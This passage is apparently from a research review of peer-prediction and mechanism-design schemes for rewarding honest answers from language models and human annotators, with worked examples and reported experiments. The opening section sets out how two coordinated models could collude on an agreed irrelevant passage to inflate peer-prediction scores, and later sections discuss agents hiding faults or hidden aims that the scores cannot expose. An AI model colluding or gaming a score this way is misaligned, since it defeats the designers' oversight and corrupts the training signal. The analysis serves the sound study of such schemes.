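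Coordinated models could exploit the length of free-form answers. Suppose two models agree on a rule that turns each question into a different, irrelevant 100-word passage. The predictor might give the passage a log-probability of −400 without help, but −10 with an identical passage to copy. Each model would score 390, whereas mean scores for honest participants in the experiments were mostly below 60. Using the same passage for every question would work less well, because it would appear in the three earlier answers and the predictor would already give it a higher probability without help.

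The first theorem doesn't rule this out. It assumes that each participant's report depends only on its own honest answer, but the colluding models base their reports on a different feature of the question. Essay graders who agree to mark on the third letter of the third word break the same assumption. Copies of one model might arrive at the same rule without communicating. Nobody has shown that training on these scores leads models to collude, but a long training run would reward any small step towards it.

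In their slides, Qiu and colleagues again propose a large and varied group, which they compare to how blockchains resist collusion. They also suggest including humans, who are less likely to follow a rule that only AI models share. Qiu says he isn't satisfied with this remedy either. A designer could at least check some answers by hand for irrelevant material, but this would be harder if the models hid the agreed pattern in their choice of words.

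### Models that judge answers

*Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) avoids some of these problems by using simpler reports. One model generates answers, and several others, called discriminators, label each answer "correct" or "incorrect". The method computes the score by comparing the discriminators' labels over a batch of questions, so it doesn't need a predictor.

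The designer divides the questions into two sets and, within each set, counts how often a pair of discriminators gives each combination of labels. She then calculates a determinant for each set by multiplying the number of times both labels are "correct" by the number of times both are "incorrect", and subtracting the product of the two counts of disagreement. She multiplies the pair's two determinants together, and a discriminator's payment is the sum of these products over all its peers.

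Suppose there are eight questions, four in each set. In the first set, two discriminators agree that two answers are correct and two are incorrect, so the determinant is 2 × 2 = 4. In the second, they agree that two answers are correct and one is incorrect, and they disagree about the fourth, so the determinant is 2 × 1 − 1 × 0 = 2. Each discriminator's score is the product of the two determinants, 4 × 2 = 8. If one discriminator labelled every answer "correct", both determinants would be zero. If it instead reversed all its labels, both determinants would change sign and their product would still be 8.

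The determinant is related to a form of mutual information that Yuqing Kong introduced in 2020, and garbling the labels can't increase the expected reward. Honest labelling is therefore a discriminator's best strategy whatever the others do. This guarantee is stronger than the equilibrium in the predictor method, but it requires at least four similar questions, and each discriminator must use the same strategy on all of them. A discriminator that could recognise a special kind of question might do better by treating it differently.

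Chen and colleagues used three discriminators with about 7 billion parameters each. Over ten rounds, their method adjusts the probability with which each model chooses each label, without changing the model's parameters, and then takes a majority vote. The table compares this vote with the best of four alternative voting methods and with the most accurate single discriminator before any adjustment.

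| Test | Best single discriminator | Best alternative vote | Vote after the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.43% | 88.61% | 91.78% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.91% | 78.03% | 87.01% |
| MMLU (many subjects) | 62.72% | 59.98% | 70.73% |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 17.41% | 18.08% | 22.54% |

The gain over the best single discriminator ranged from about 1 to 8 percentage points. Much of the larger improvement in individual models came from weak discriminators catching up with the strongest. On MMLU, one weak discriminator rose from 42.38% to 69.04%, while the initially strongest rose from 62.72% to 68.19%. On GPQA, the final accuracy of 22.54% was still slightly below the 25% expected from random guessing among four options. The discriminators apparently knew too little about these questions for the game to help much.

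Chen and colleagues assume that the discriminators' judgements are independent given the truth, and justify this by running the models separately. This prevents the models from copying one another, but they could still make the same errors if they learned them from similar training data. Such shared errors wouldn't remove the incentive to label honestly, but they would make the majority vote less reliable.

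The proof that the discriminators settle on honest labels also assumes that they start close to honest labelling and stay close to it during the updates. None of the discriminators in the experiments had instructions to deceive. The results therefore show that peer scores can help cooperative models combine what they know. Qiu and colleagues' experiments are better evidence about models that try to mislead.

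## AI agents scored on beliefs the designer already knows

Qiu and colleagues use a predictor to work out how one model's answer is related to another's. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, instead assume that the designer already knows what each type of agent believes about the other agents' types. An agent's *type* is what it can do, what it has observed and what it wants. The designer has a list of the possible types but doesn't know which one a particular AI agent has. Bergemann and colleagues prove that this knowledge can be enough to make agents report their types honestly and then act as the designer wishes. Their paper contains no experiments.

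### Two agents and an unknown state

In their example, an unknown state is 1 or 0 with equal probability, and each of two agents chooses action 1 or 0. The human wants both actions to match the state, but the agents prefer action 1 whatever the state is. Without rewards, both choose 1, which matches the state half the time.

Each agent is of type H or type L. In state 1, both are H. In state 0, one is H and the other is L, and each agent is equally likely to be type L. For example, suppose two agents check a software update before installing it on separate systems. State 1 means the update is safe, and type L means the agent has found a fault. If the update is unsafe, exactly one agent finds the fault, but both would still rather install it.

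An L agent therefore knows that the update is unsafe and that the other agent is H. An H agent assigns a 2/3 probability to the update being safe and the other agent also being H. Neither agent is an expert in advance, and whichever happens to receive the conclusive signal, L, is better informed.

The mechanism works as follows.

1. Each agent reports H or L.
2. The designer converts each report into a forecast that the other agent will report H. The forecast is 2/3 after a report of H and 1 after a report of L.
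3. The designer scores each forecast with a quadratic rule, which is twice the probability that the forecast gave to the actual report, minus the sum of the squares of its probabilities.
4. The designer tells both agents to choose action 1 if both reported H, and action 0 otherwise.
5. If both obey, each agent receives its score minus whatever it gains from the action itself. If either disobeys, both receive an unlimited penalty.

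A report of H scores 7/9 if the other agent also reports H and 1/9 if it reports L. A report of L scores 1 if the other agent reports H and −1 if it reports L. If the other agent is honest, the expected scores are these:

| Agent's true type | Chance that the other reports H | Expected score for reporting H | Expected score for reporting L |
|---|---|---|---|
| H | 2/3 | 5/9 | 1/3 |
| L | 1 | 7/9 | 1 |

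Both types earn 2/9 more by being honest. The two honest reports together reveal the state, so the agents always take the right action.

The L agent is like the only reviewer who notices a hidden flaw in a proposal, but the L agent scores better by being honest, because the designer knows what an agent that has found the fault will expect.

### Why distinct beliefs are enough

The same method works for any finite list of types. If an agent reports type *t*, the others report *r* and everyone obeys, the agent receives

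$$\Lambda\left[2\beta_t(r)-\sum_s \beta_t(s)^2\right]-u_t.$$

Here $\beta_t$ is the belief that the designer attaches to type *t*, *s* ranges over the others' possible reports, and $u_t$ is what an agent of type *t* gains from the actions. The designer chooses the multiplier Λ.

Under the quadratic rule, a false report lowers the expected score by the squared distance between the agent's true belief and the belief attached to the report. Let δ be the smallest such distance between any two types on the list. A lie can also bring a benefit, because the designer then cancels the wrong preference. If this benefit is at most *M*, honesty is best whenever

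$$\Lambda\geq\frac{M}{\delta}.$$

In the software example, both types have the same preference, so *M* is zero and any positive multiplier works. If an agent could gain 3 units from having the wrong preference cancelled, the multiplier would have to be at least 3 ÷ (2/9), or 13.5.

The unlimited penalty ensures that the agents obey, so the designer can obtain any pattern of behaviour they are able to carry out, even one they all dislike. The agents don't need a common prior, and their beliefs can be false, as long as the designer knows them. However, the designer may need to know the true state before paying, because the general formula cancels preferences that can depend on the state. This isn't necessary in the software example, because the agents like action 1 equally in both states.

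The theorem shows that honesty is an equilibrium, but not that it is the only one. Suppose the first agent always reports H and the second always reports L. The first scores 1/9 and would score −1 if it switched, while the second scores 1 and would score 7/9 if it switched. This is therefore also an equilibrium, even though the reports contain no information. Both agents then always choose action 0, which is right half the time, so the human does no better than without the mechanism.

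### The auction result behind the method

The idea comes from Cremer and McLean (1988). *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions* identifies the conditions under which a seller who doesn't know what bidders are willing to pay can earn as much on average as one who does. The seller uses lotteries that exploit what bidders know about one another.

For example, suppose a painting is worth 20 to some bidders and 10 to others. A bidder with the high value thinks her rival also has the high value with probability 0.7, while a bidder with the low value puts this probability at 0.3. The seller could require anyone who claims the low value to accept a side bet that pays 7.5 if the rival also claims the low value and costs 17.5 if the rival claims the high one. An honest low-value bidder expects to break even on the bet. A high-value bidder who pretends to have the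 low value expects to lose 10 on it, which is the most the lie could save her.

Real bidders may be unable or unwilling to take such bets. *Extraction of the Surplus in Standard Auctions* (Amarante, 2003) cites a proof by Robert that the result fails if bidders are risk-averse or their losses are limited. Bergemann and colleagues point out that rewards for AI agents need not cost money, and they assume that the rewards have no limit. Some training methods don't fit this assumption. Qiu and colleagues used scores only to determine which answer in each pair counted as better, so multiplying every score by 1,000 would not have affected the training.

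The method also requires agents with different aims to have different beliefs. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in *An Introduction into Robust Mechanism Design*, credit Neeman with showing in 2004 that the auction result fails when agents' beliefs about others don't correspond one to one with their own preferences. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, found that such failures are typical if the set of possible priors includes every mixture of its members and beliefs don't determine preferences under at least one of those priors.

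So the score can't expose an AI agent's hidden aim if that aim doesn't change what the agent expects of its peers. Suppose some H agents gain 3 units instead of 1 from action 1, but have the same beliefs as other H agents. An agent with this larger gain can pass as an ordinary H agent without lowering its expected score, and the designer then cancels only 1 of its 3 units. Raising the multiplier doesn't help, because the difference between the expected scores is zero.

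### When the designer is wrong about a belief

Suppose an H agent believes the other agent is H with probability *p*, while the designer still assumes 2/3. The agent expects a score of 1/9 + 2*p*/3 for reporting H and 2*p* − 1 for reporting L. These are equal when *p* is 5/6, halfway between the two forecasts, because the report whose forecast is closer to the agent's belief has the higher expected score. When *p* is above 5/6, the agent expects a higher score from lying.

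At a belief of 0.9, for example, honesty has an expected score of 0.71 and lying has one of 0.80. The designer can't correct this with larger rewards, because the multiplier applies to both scores and so also multiplies the gain from lying. That gain is 0.09 with a multiplier of 1, 8.9 with a multiplier of 100 and 89 with a multiplier of 1,000. If the update is safe, the agent's false report of a fault stops both agents from installing it.

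A mistake about L agents is more dangerous. Suppose an agent has found a fault and thinks there is a 20% chance that the other agent has found it too. It expects 0.60 for reporting the fault and 0.64 for hiding it. If it hides the fault and the other agent has missed it, the designer tells both agents to install an unsafe update.

The margin for error shrinks as types become more alike. The theorem applies to two types that put the probability of H at 0.90 and 0.91, because their beliefs differ. But if a type could gain 3 units by lying, the multiplier would have to be at least 15,000, and an error of just over 0.005 in the designer's figure could make the lower type score higher by lying. Work on auctions has reached similar conclusions. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) describes a result by Chen and Xiong that sufficiently small changes in the prior cost the seller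 little, but finds that full extraction can fail when information about beliefs is too imprecise.

The effect of a false belief also depends on how the reward influences the agent. Suppose H agents meet another H agent two-thirds of the time but believe they do so 90% of the time. An agent that reasons from this belief will lie. But honest reports earn 5/9 on average and false ones 1/3, so if the reward affects the agent only through repeated training, training should favour honesty whatever the agent believes. The designer then needs to know how often the types actually occur together. This is easier to estimate than a belief, but estimating it still requires some honest reports.

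### Known beliefs, predictors and robust mechanisms

Bergemann and colleagues point out that their mechanism doesn't need Qiu and colleagues' predictor and also elicits agents' abilities and preferences, as well as information about the question. But this wider scope requires the designer to know more in advance. A designer can test several predictors on questions with known answers, but would find it harder to check a list of every possible type of agent and its beliefs.

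Bergemann and Morris, two of the three authors, have long criticised assumptions of this kind. In the abstract of *Robust Mechanism Design* (2005), they write that the field "assumes too much common knowledge". They trace the concern to the economist Robert Wilson, who in 1987 objected to treating one agent's beliefs about another as common knowledge. The 2026 paper presents peer scoring as a benchmark and suggests that it might motivate mechanisms that depend less on the details of agents' beliefs. The UK AI Security Institute, which funded the paper, also asks in its research agenda *Economic Theory and Game Theory* whether robust mechanism design can relax the assumptions behind alignment proposals.

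### Whether models have stable beliefs about one another

Bergemann and colleagues acknowledge that current AI agents may lack sophisticated beliefs about one another's beliefs. The software example only requires an agent to hold a stable probability for the other agent's type and to base its reports on that probability.

The most capable models seem to come close to this within a single run. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave nine models medical and scientific cases, as well as transcripts of Werewolf, a game in which players try to identify a hidden enemy. They asked 16 questions about each case, including requests for probabilities, decisions and bets. For capable models, a single number inferred from some of the answers ranked the others correctly about 80 to 95% of the time. For the best models, one stated probability provided more than 90% of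 this predictive power. A designer could therefore ask such models for their beliefs instead of assuming them, but would also have to reward honest answers.

But the same model can have different beliefs in different runs. Smolin and Wilder tested this with Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, which are less capable than the best models in the study. About half of the variation in each model's probabilities for the same case depended on the reasoning it happened to generate first. If H agents' beliefs were normally distributed across runs with a mean of 2/3 and a standard deviation of 0.15, they would exceed the 5/6 threshold in roughly 13% of runs.

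Agents' beliefs also change with how their opponents are described. *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans* (Kim, 2025) tested 28 models on a game in which the player whose guess is closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A player who expects everyone to reason perfectly guesses 0. Of the 28 models, 21 guessed lower against AI opponents (typically 0) than against humans (typically 20). This is more direct evidence that models have expectations about their opponents than that they are self-aware, which is Kim's interpretation. Such expectations can reasonably depend on who the opponents are, so the designer has to know what each agent has learned about its peers.

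Smaller models often fail to act on their beliefs. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) decoded beliefs about opponents from the internal activations of three open models with 20 to 70 billion parameters. In repeated two-player games, acting on those beliefs would have improved the models' payoffs about 95% of the time. The correlation between the models' belief updates and Bayesian updates also fell by more than half by the tenth round.

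In *Instrumenting Failure*, Kingston, Singh and Blair (2026) asked three models with 12 to 14 billion parameters what they believed about an opponent's hidden cards or position. On a scale from 0 to 1, the answers missed the correct belief about an opponent who plays an equilibrium strategy by 0.25 to 0.29 on average. In the software example, an error of that size in the wrong direction would exceed the margin of 1/6. Even where the models responded to the situation, their actions matched their stated beliefs at most 19 percentage points more often than chance.

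More capable models may have steadier beliefs that are still not distinct from those of other models. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models from six laboratories to predict how often they would, for example, lie under pressure or abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The models' predictions correlated at 0.27 with their own behaviour and 0.25 with other models' behaviour. Frontier models showed no clear advantage in predicting behaviour specific to themselves. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the predictions mostly describe AI assistants in general.

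If models with different tendencies share one general picture of AI assistants, they may expect the same things of their peers. A deceptive model and an honest one would then have identical beliefs, and no multiplier could separate them. The evidence for this is indirect, because Blandfort and Pawar didn't ask models about particular peers in a shared task. An agent that has seen its peers' work may form more specific expectations.

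## Human labellers who may copy a language model

Someone hired to label data in a peer-prediction scheme can submit a language model's answer as her own judgement. Buyers of labels often want human judgements, for example to learn which of two chatbot answers people prefer. If workers copy a model, the buyer gets the model's answers instead and may train another model on them. *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) reports that multiple contractors who help to improve OpenAI's models have lost their jobs for using AI in this work.

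*Evaluating LLM-corrupted Crowdsourcing Data Without Ground Truth* (Zhang, Pang and colleagues, 2025) proposes a score for multiple-choice labels, which have no writing style that could reveal copying. The score measures how closely workers' labels are related after accounting for labels that the buyer herself obtains from a language model. In this setting, an expert is someone whose answers carry information that the model's label lacks.

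### How often paid annotators use models

Estimates of how many participants use a language model vary widely between platforms. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a short privacy survey on Prolific and Mechanical Turk in mid-2025 and recorded what participants typed and pasted. They suspected 8% of participants on Prolific of using a language model, compared with 83.7% on Mechanical Turk, with about 50 people in each group. They suspected none of another 50 Prolific participants who were asked not to use AI, but a fall from four people to none could be chance. Disabling copy and paste on Mechanical Turk reduced suspected use, but it was still at least 27.5%, and 29.4% of the responses were then useless, such as "yes" in reply to an open-ended question.

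*Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports possible signs of model use among 45% of participants in a Prolific study. Xu and Malkin treat this as an upper bound, because people also copy and paste for other reasons. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* by Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) reports that 44 of 100 researchers who had collected free-text answers from crowds had noticed answers written by models. The share was 60% among those with more than five years' experience, so less experienced researchers may have missed some of these answers.

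Most of this evidence concerns written answers, and people may not copy multiple-choice labels as often. In Xu and Malkin's survey, 67.4% of suspected model users answered a multiple-choice comprehension question correctly, compared with 90.9% of other respondents. Three leading chatbots answered it correctly, so probably many of the suspected users were clicking carelessly rather than copying. Buyers of labels therefore have to allow for carelessness as well as copying.

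Some respondents may be software agents rather than people. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon and colleagues (2026) detected agents in 11 to 16% of responses from Mechanical Turk and at most 1% from nine other platforms. *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* reports much higher figures. On seven platforms, 6 to 41% of participants failed its tests, compared with 2.4% of people tested in person. Prolific funded Gordon and colleagues' study and built its detector. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, the political scientist Sean Westwood objects that outsiders cannot check the detector.

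### Scoring what the model's label leaves out

Suppose the true answer to each question is equally likely to be "yes" or "no". A language model is right 80% of the time, and honest workers are right 90% of the time, independently of the model and of one another. Two workers who copy the model's label always agree, while two honest workers agree 82% of the time. Subtracting how often each pair agrees across different questions doesn't remove the copiers' advantage, because that rate is 50% for both pairs.

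Zhang and colleagues therefore apply the Correlated Agreement mechanism separately to each group of questions that the model labels the same way.

1. The buyer obtains a language model's label for each question, or for a sample of them.
2. She sorts the questions into groups according to the model's label.
3. Within each group, a worker gains a point if her label and a random peer's label for the same question form a pair that is more common than chance. She loses a point if her label and the peer's label for another question in the group form such a pair.
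4. The buyer averages the points, giving each group a weight equal to its share of the questions.

The correct answer is "yes" for 80% of the questions that the model labels "yes", so an honest worker answers "yes" to 74% of them. Two honest workers both answer "yes" to 65%, compared with 54.8% if their answers were unrelated. This difference, about 0.10, is the covariance of their answers. Agreement on "no" exceeds chance by the same amount, so an honest worker's expected score is about 0.205. Copiers always answer "yes" in this group, so their agreement is the same on every question and the two parts of their score cancel to zero.

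| Pair of workers | Agreement on the same question | Expected score without the model's label | Expected score given the model's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two honest workers | 82% | 0.32 | 0.205 |
| An honest worker and a copier | 74% | 0.24 | 0 |
| Two copiers | 100% | 0.50 | 0 |

Kong and Schoenebeck's essay scheme also conditions on signals that take little effort to get, but it needs graders to report them, whereas here the buyer can produce the signal herself.

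Zhang and colleagues prove two guarantees for a buyer who already knows which pairs of labels to reward. The first is that no strategy can pay much more than honest work if the buyer's labels account for nearly everything that copied labels share with the truth and with one another. The second needs a weaker condition, but assumes that workers either judge a question themselves, copy the model's label or enter a random one. The condition is that, after accounting for the buyer's labels, two honest workers' answers are more closely related than two copiers' answers, or a copier's and an honest worker's.

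### When workers use a different model

Suppose the copiers all use a second model that is also right 80% of the time but makes its mistakes independently of the buyer's model. The buyer's labels then explain little of the copiers' agreement. Two copiers score 0.435, more than twice as much as two honest workers. If all her peers are honest, a worker still does better by being honest, since copying would score only 0.154. But once more than about 15% of her possible peers use the second model, she can expect to earn more by copying it too.

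Two copiers score less than two honest workers as long as the buyer's labels match the copied ones at least 88% of the time and differ from them only at random.

When the buyer doesn't know which model workers use, Zhang and colleagues suggest calculating the score separately with labels from each likely model and keeping the lowest. In the example, labels from the second model would reduce its copiers' score to zero, while honest workers would still score 0.205. In their test, the simulated copiers used two models and the buyer had labels from both, so the test doesn't show what happens when a model is missing from her list.

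The problem is smaller if each copier uses a different model and the models' mistakes are independent. A copier is then just a less accurate worker, scoring 0.154 against an honest peer and 0.115 against another copier. But Denisov-Blanch and colleagues found that models from different developers give correlated answers, so this independence is doubtful.

### Partial copying

A worker who judges a random half of the questions herself and copies a language model on the rest scores 0.102 against honest peers, half the honest score. If the copied labels match the buyer's, they earn nothing, so she is paid only for the questions she judges.

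Workers may instead consult the model when they are unsure. Suppose half the questions are easy, and everyone answers all of the easy ones and 80% of the hard ones correctly. A worker who follows the model on the hard questions is still right 90% of the time, but her expected score falls from 0.225 to 0.148. The lower score is appropriate if the buyer wants independent human judgement, but it penalises a sensible use of AI if the buyer only wants correct labels. Zhang and colleagues leave the distinction between cheating and productive collaboration to future work.

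People can also move towards a model's answer without copying it. In an experiment with 410 annotators, *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) found that those who saw a model's suggestions often adopted them, which shifted the distribution of labels towards the model's. The suggestions made annotators more confident but no faster. Labels influenced this way depend on both the annotator's impression and the model's answer, so the weaker of the two guarantees doesn't cover them.

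### Experts who agree with the model

An expert can give the same answer as the model without losing points. Suppose she is always right and her peers are ordinary honest workers. When the model's label is correct, she agrees with it and expects 0.16 points. When it is wrong, she corrects it and expects 0.64, whereas a copier would expect −0.64. Her average is 0.256, higher than an ordinary worker's 0.205. But a copier also expects 0.16 on each question that the model gets right, so the buyer can't tell an expert from a copier on a batch where the model makes no mistakes.

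Such batches become more common as models improve. The expected score for honest work follows Dasgupta and Ghosh's formula, with the model's accuracy in place of the share of "yes" answers. Raising that accuracy from 80% to 98% reduces an honest worker's expected score from 0.205 to 0.025. If each worker labels 73 questions and most peers are honest, a randomly chosen honest worker would outscore a random copier about 98% of the time with the weaker model, but only about 63% of the time with the stronger one.

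A model that is more accurate than the workers can reverse the ranking of experts and non-experts. Suppose the model is always right, while ordinary workers all make the same mistake on 10% of questions. Given the model's label, their answers vary only because of the shared mistake, and each of them scores 0.18 for it. An expert who avoids the mistake always matches the model and scores zero, as does a worker who copies the model. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their method could reward the wrong correlations if models surpass people, and recommend it for subjective questions or those where human experts set the standard.

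The method uses one scoring table for all workers, so it can also penalise honest experts who usually disagree with the majority, as in the bird-labelling example.

### Tests with simulated copiers

Zhang and colleagues used two sets of real labels. In one, Mechanical Turk workers judged whether 3,459 social media comments were hateful, offensive or toxic. In the other, Prolific workers compared pairs of chatbot answers to 10,461 prompts. The researchers replaced some workers with simulated ones that copied a language model, answered at random or mostly gave the most common label. Each type made up at most 20% of the workers.

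The table shows how often a randomly chosen original worker scored higher than a randomly chosen simulated cheater when the cheaters and the buyer both used GPT-4. A random score would give 0.50. The Dawid–Skene method estimates each worker's accuracy from everyone's labels.

| Labels | Plain agreement | Correlated Agreement | Dawid–Skene | Conditioned on the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hateful | 0.66 | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.85 |
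| Offensive | 0.80 | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.94 |
| Toxic | 0.60 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Preferred answer | 0.65 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.85 |

Conditioning made little difference on the comments but a large difference on the preferences. In the worst tenth of the simulated preference crowds, Correlated Agreement achieved no more than 0.43, compared with 0.77 for the conditioned score. The conditioned score usually did better than Correlated Agreement even when the buyer had the model's labels for only half of the questions. However, the Dawid–Skene method was better at detecting cheaters in the preference data when the copiers used GPT-3.5 (0.96 against 0.91) or Microsoft's small Phi model (0.97 against 0.93).

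When the buyer used the same model as the copiers, the labels met the weaker of the two theoretical conditions in every comparison except GPT-4 on preferences. There, two copies were more closely related than two people's labels (0.256 against 0.225 on the researchers' measure), even after conditioning on a third GPT-4 answer. The score still detected these copiers, probably because most of their peers were human. In a crowd like Xu and Malkin's Mechanical Turk sample, most peers might be copiers. If 80% were, an honest worker's expected score in the yes-or-no example would fall from 0.205 to 0.041, even if the buyer used exactly the same model.

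The simulations treat all the original workers as honest, although some may have cheated, and nobody's pay depended on the score. They therefore show that a buyer can detect many copiers under favourable conditions, but not that workers would stop copying if she based their pay on the score.

### Hidden questions and bonuses

Buyers can also mix in questions whose answers they already know, a form of spot-checking. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend hidden questions that have nearly certain answers and look like the rest. They select the comparisons for which a reward model, which is trained to predict which answer people prefer, makes its most certain predictions. In an experiment with 90 Prolific annotators, these questions separated accurate annotators from inaccurate ones better than obvious attention checks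 such as "Please select the first option".

A question that a reward model finds easy is probably easy for a language model too, so a worker who copies a language model would pass a check made of such questions. A buyer worried about copying would do better to hide check questions that experts have settled and that popular models get wrong. If honest workers were still right 90% of the time on five such questions, they would average 4.5 correct answers, while a copier would get none. Finding these questions takes expert time, and honest workers may do worse on them if they are unusually hard.

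*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), by largely the same researchers, studies another check on annotators. Annotators see the same comparison twice, and the check is whether they give the same answer both times. This allows for real differences in taste, since annotators need to agree only with themselves. But the researchers assume that careless annotators answer at random, and someone who copies a model that answers consistently would also pass.

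Both papers also analyse how much checking a bonus requires. Annotators who earn a single bonus for passing a test can reduce their effort until they only just expect to pass. The buyer's loss compared with observing quality directly therefore shrinks only in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n\log n}$ for *n* checked answers, so going from 100 checks to 400 reduces it by about 56%. If pay instead rises steadily with measured quality, the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*, and the same increase reduces it by 75%. These results assume that the checks measure effort, which they don't when a labeller can pass them by copying a language model without reading the question.
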